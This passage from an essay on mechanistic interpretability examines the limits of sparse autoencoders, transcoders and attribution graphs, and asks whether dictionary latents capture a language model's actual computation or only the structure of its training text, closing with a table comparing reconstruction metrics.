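where m_ij is a fixed number for each pair of features. Every term is a product. So even if the network stores all its features as directions that add, it computes with pairs of them, and a graph with frozen attention omits that step.

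Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this omission with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traces the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, they found latents that respond to correct answers and affect the output, apparently through attention. Such a graph could still have a high replacement score, because the score takes the attention patterns as given and covers only the remaining influence.

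By default, the graph also leaves out inactive latents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team found latents that favour declining to answer. Familiar names suppress these latents, so explaining why the model answers a question about a famous person requires knowing that they are inactive and why.

Even the paths visible in a replacement model may not be the ones the original model uses. The team changed the values of latents in local replacement models and made the corresponding changes in the original network. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The effects diverged considerably more over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they had lower reconstruction error.

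One cause may be that a cross-layer transcoder can skip layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the transcoders for separate layers showed a seven-step path of latents for Copenhagen, and a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated steps into latents in layer 1. The sparsity penalty probably encourages this, since one latent that writes to seven layers can incur a smaller penalty than seven latents that write to one layer each. If the network builds up the signal in steps, the cross-layer transcoder's shorter account is easier to read but wrong about how the computation proceeds.

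### Variables of the data or of the model

A dictionary could pass all these reconstruction tests and still describe the training text rather than the network. Lucius Bushnaq illustrated this with an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The later layers draw from those numbers and have no variable for "giraffe". A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would still tend to find latents for giraffes and elephants, because one latent per animal is far sparser than fifty numbers that are always in use. Those latents could reconstruct the activations perfectly, but they wouldn't show how someone could make the model draw a unicorn by setting the fifty numbers by hand.

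One reply was that a language model does thousands of different things, but only a few at a time. A dictionary covering all of them has no room for a thousand animal latents if fifty will do, so its limited size pushes it towards learning the network's own compact variables. The variables for any one task would also be inactive most of the time, as sparse coding requires. This is plausible for rare tasks, but the model of Michaud and colleagues suggests that a very common task could still take up a large share of the latents.

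Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai later generalised the argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations, from features of the model, which give the simplest account of its computation. They describe several ways the two can differ. For example, a network may treat two inputs as independent even though they always lie on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, but nothing in the network depends on it. Or the network may divide a curve into 100 parts, with fine divisions where it needs precision, while a dictionary divides it into 500 parts according to where the data lie.

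Another of their examples concerns by-products of a calculation, and a smaller version shows the difficulty. A network can compute the absolute value of x with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The neurons' activation is (3, 0) when x is 3 and (0, 3) when x is −3. The next layer reads only the sum, so it receives 3 in both cases. A sparse autoencoder with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs every activation exactly with one active latent, so it scores perfectly on L0, FVU and cross-entropy recovered. Its latents represent "x is positive" and "x is negative", but the variable the network passes on is |x|.

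In Chughtai and Bushnaq's version, ten neurons approximate x² and the next layer reads one direction out of ten. They imagine a layer that computes 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons, so the groups of neurons overlap. A dictionary would then contain many directions that seem related to a task but don't match the direction the network uses. The layer's activations alone don't identify that direction. In the small example, the missing information is in the next layer's weights, (1, 1). A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations reveals it.

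The most common objection in that discussion was that researchers can test a latent by intervening on it, and that if changing the latent changes the output as predicted, the network must be using something there. The authors agreed that this is some evidence, but a direction close to the true one might also pass the test, and it is often unclear what result an intervention should produce.

Another commenter argued that a dictionary can be useful without matching the network's units, since a reader can still learn from a latent for "red square" that the model represents red and square. Bushnaq and Chughtai replied that neurons also contain all the information, with no reconstruction error, and that the reason for decomposing activations is to find better units than neurons. Their reply seems right if the goal is to reverse-engineer the network, but for someone who wants to know what a text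 has made the model represent, readable latents are an improvement on neurons even if they don't match the network's units.

The same discussion corrected the claim that sparse autoencoders always favour compounds such as "red square". Suppose an activation combines two groups of features, with three active in each. Separate latents need 3 + 3 = 6 active at a time, while latents for every combination need 3 × 3 = 9, so a sparsity penalty favours the separate ones. With only one active in each group, as with the coloured shapes earlier, the penalty favours compounds. The network's own representation may not match what the penalty favours in either case, because it depends on which variables later layers can easily use. The authors accepted that their argument was not conclusive.

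Experiments on untrained networks give some evidence of how often latents reflect only the structure of text. If they do, they should look similar in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In an early informal test on Pythia-70M, most latents from the random network had no obvious pattern, which suggested that a trained network's latents reflect more than the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* covers a wide range of Pythia sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many of these settings, autoencoders for random and trained networks had similar reconstruction errors, and automatic explanations of their latents scored similarly. A trained network's latents may still be richer in ways these tests don't measure, but a good score can't establish that a latent is part of the model's computation.

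Transcoders use more information about the network than sparse autoencoders do, because they have to predict what an MLP does. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider them an improvement but think similar problems remain. If an MLP only rotates a plane in which the data follow a curve, a transcoder can still divide the curve into segments and predict where each one goes. Ameisen and colleagues found something like this over-division in practice. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest penalising the connections between features in different layers, or decomposing the network's weights instead of its activations.

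### What each figure can tell us

None of these studies measures the fraction of a model's computation that lies outside a linear dictionary. Measuring it would require an agreed unit of computation and a dictionary with an atom for everything the network stores as a direction. Without such a dictionary, errors caused by missing atoms and poor encoders would count as evidence against linearity. The closest attempts are by Engels and colleagues, who split the error into parts, and Claflin, who compared a correction with and without products of latents.

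| Measure | Result | Compared with | Does it isolate nonlinear structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as pretraining compute, Gao and colleagues | Equivalent to 10% of GPT-4's compute | Compute used to pretrain GPT-4 | No |
| Cross-entropy recovered, Gao and colleagues | 98.2% | Loss added by zeroing the activation | No |
| KL divergence, Gurnee | 2 to 4.5 times as large | Random errors of equal length | No |
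| KL divergence, Lee and Heimersheim | About equal in layer 6, varies elsewhere | Differences between two activations, at equal length | No |
| Loss from each part of the error, Engels and colleagues | Roughly proportional to size | Loss added by the whole error | It isolates nonlinear error, which linear features can also cause |
| KL improvement from products, Claflin | About 1 percentage point | Excess divergence of an autoencoder alone | Only pairwise products, in one small model |
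| Matching next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues | 50% | Tokens the 18-layer model predicts correctly with under 80% confidence | No |
| Influence starting at error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues | About 39% in one graph | All influence on the output, with attention frozen | No |
| Effects of changing latents, Ameisen and colleagues | Cosine of about 0.8 after one layer | Effects of the same changes in the original model | No |
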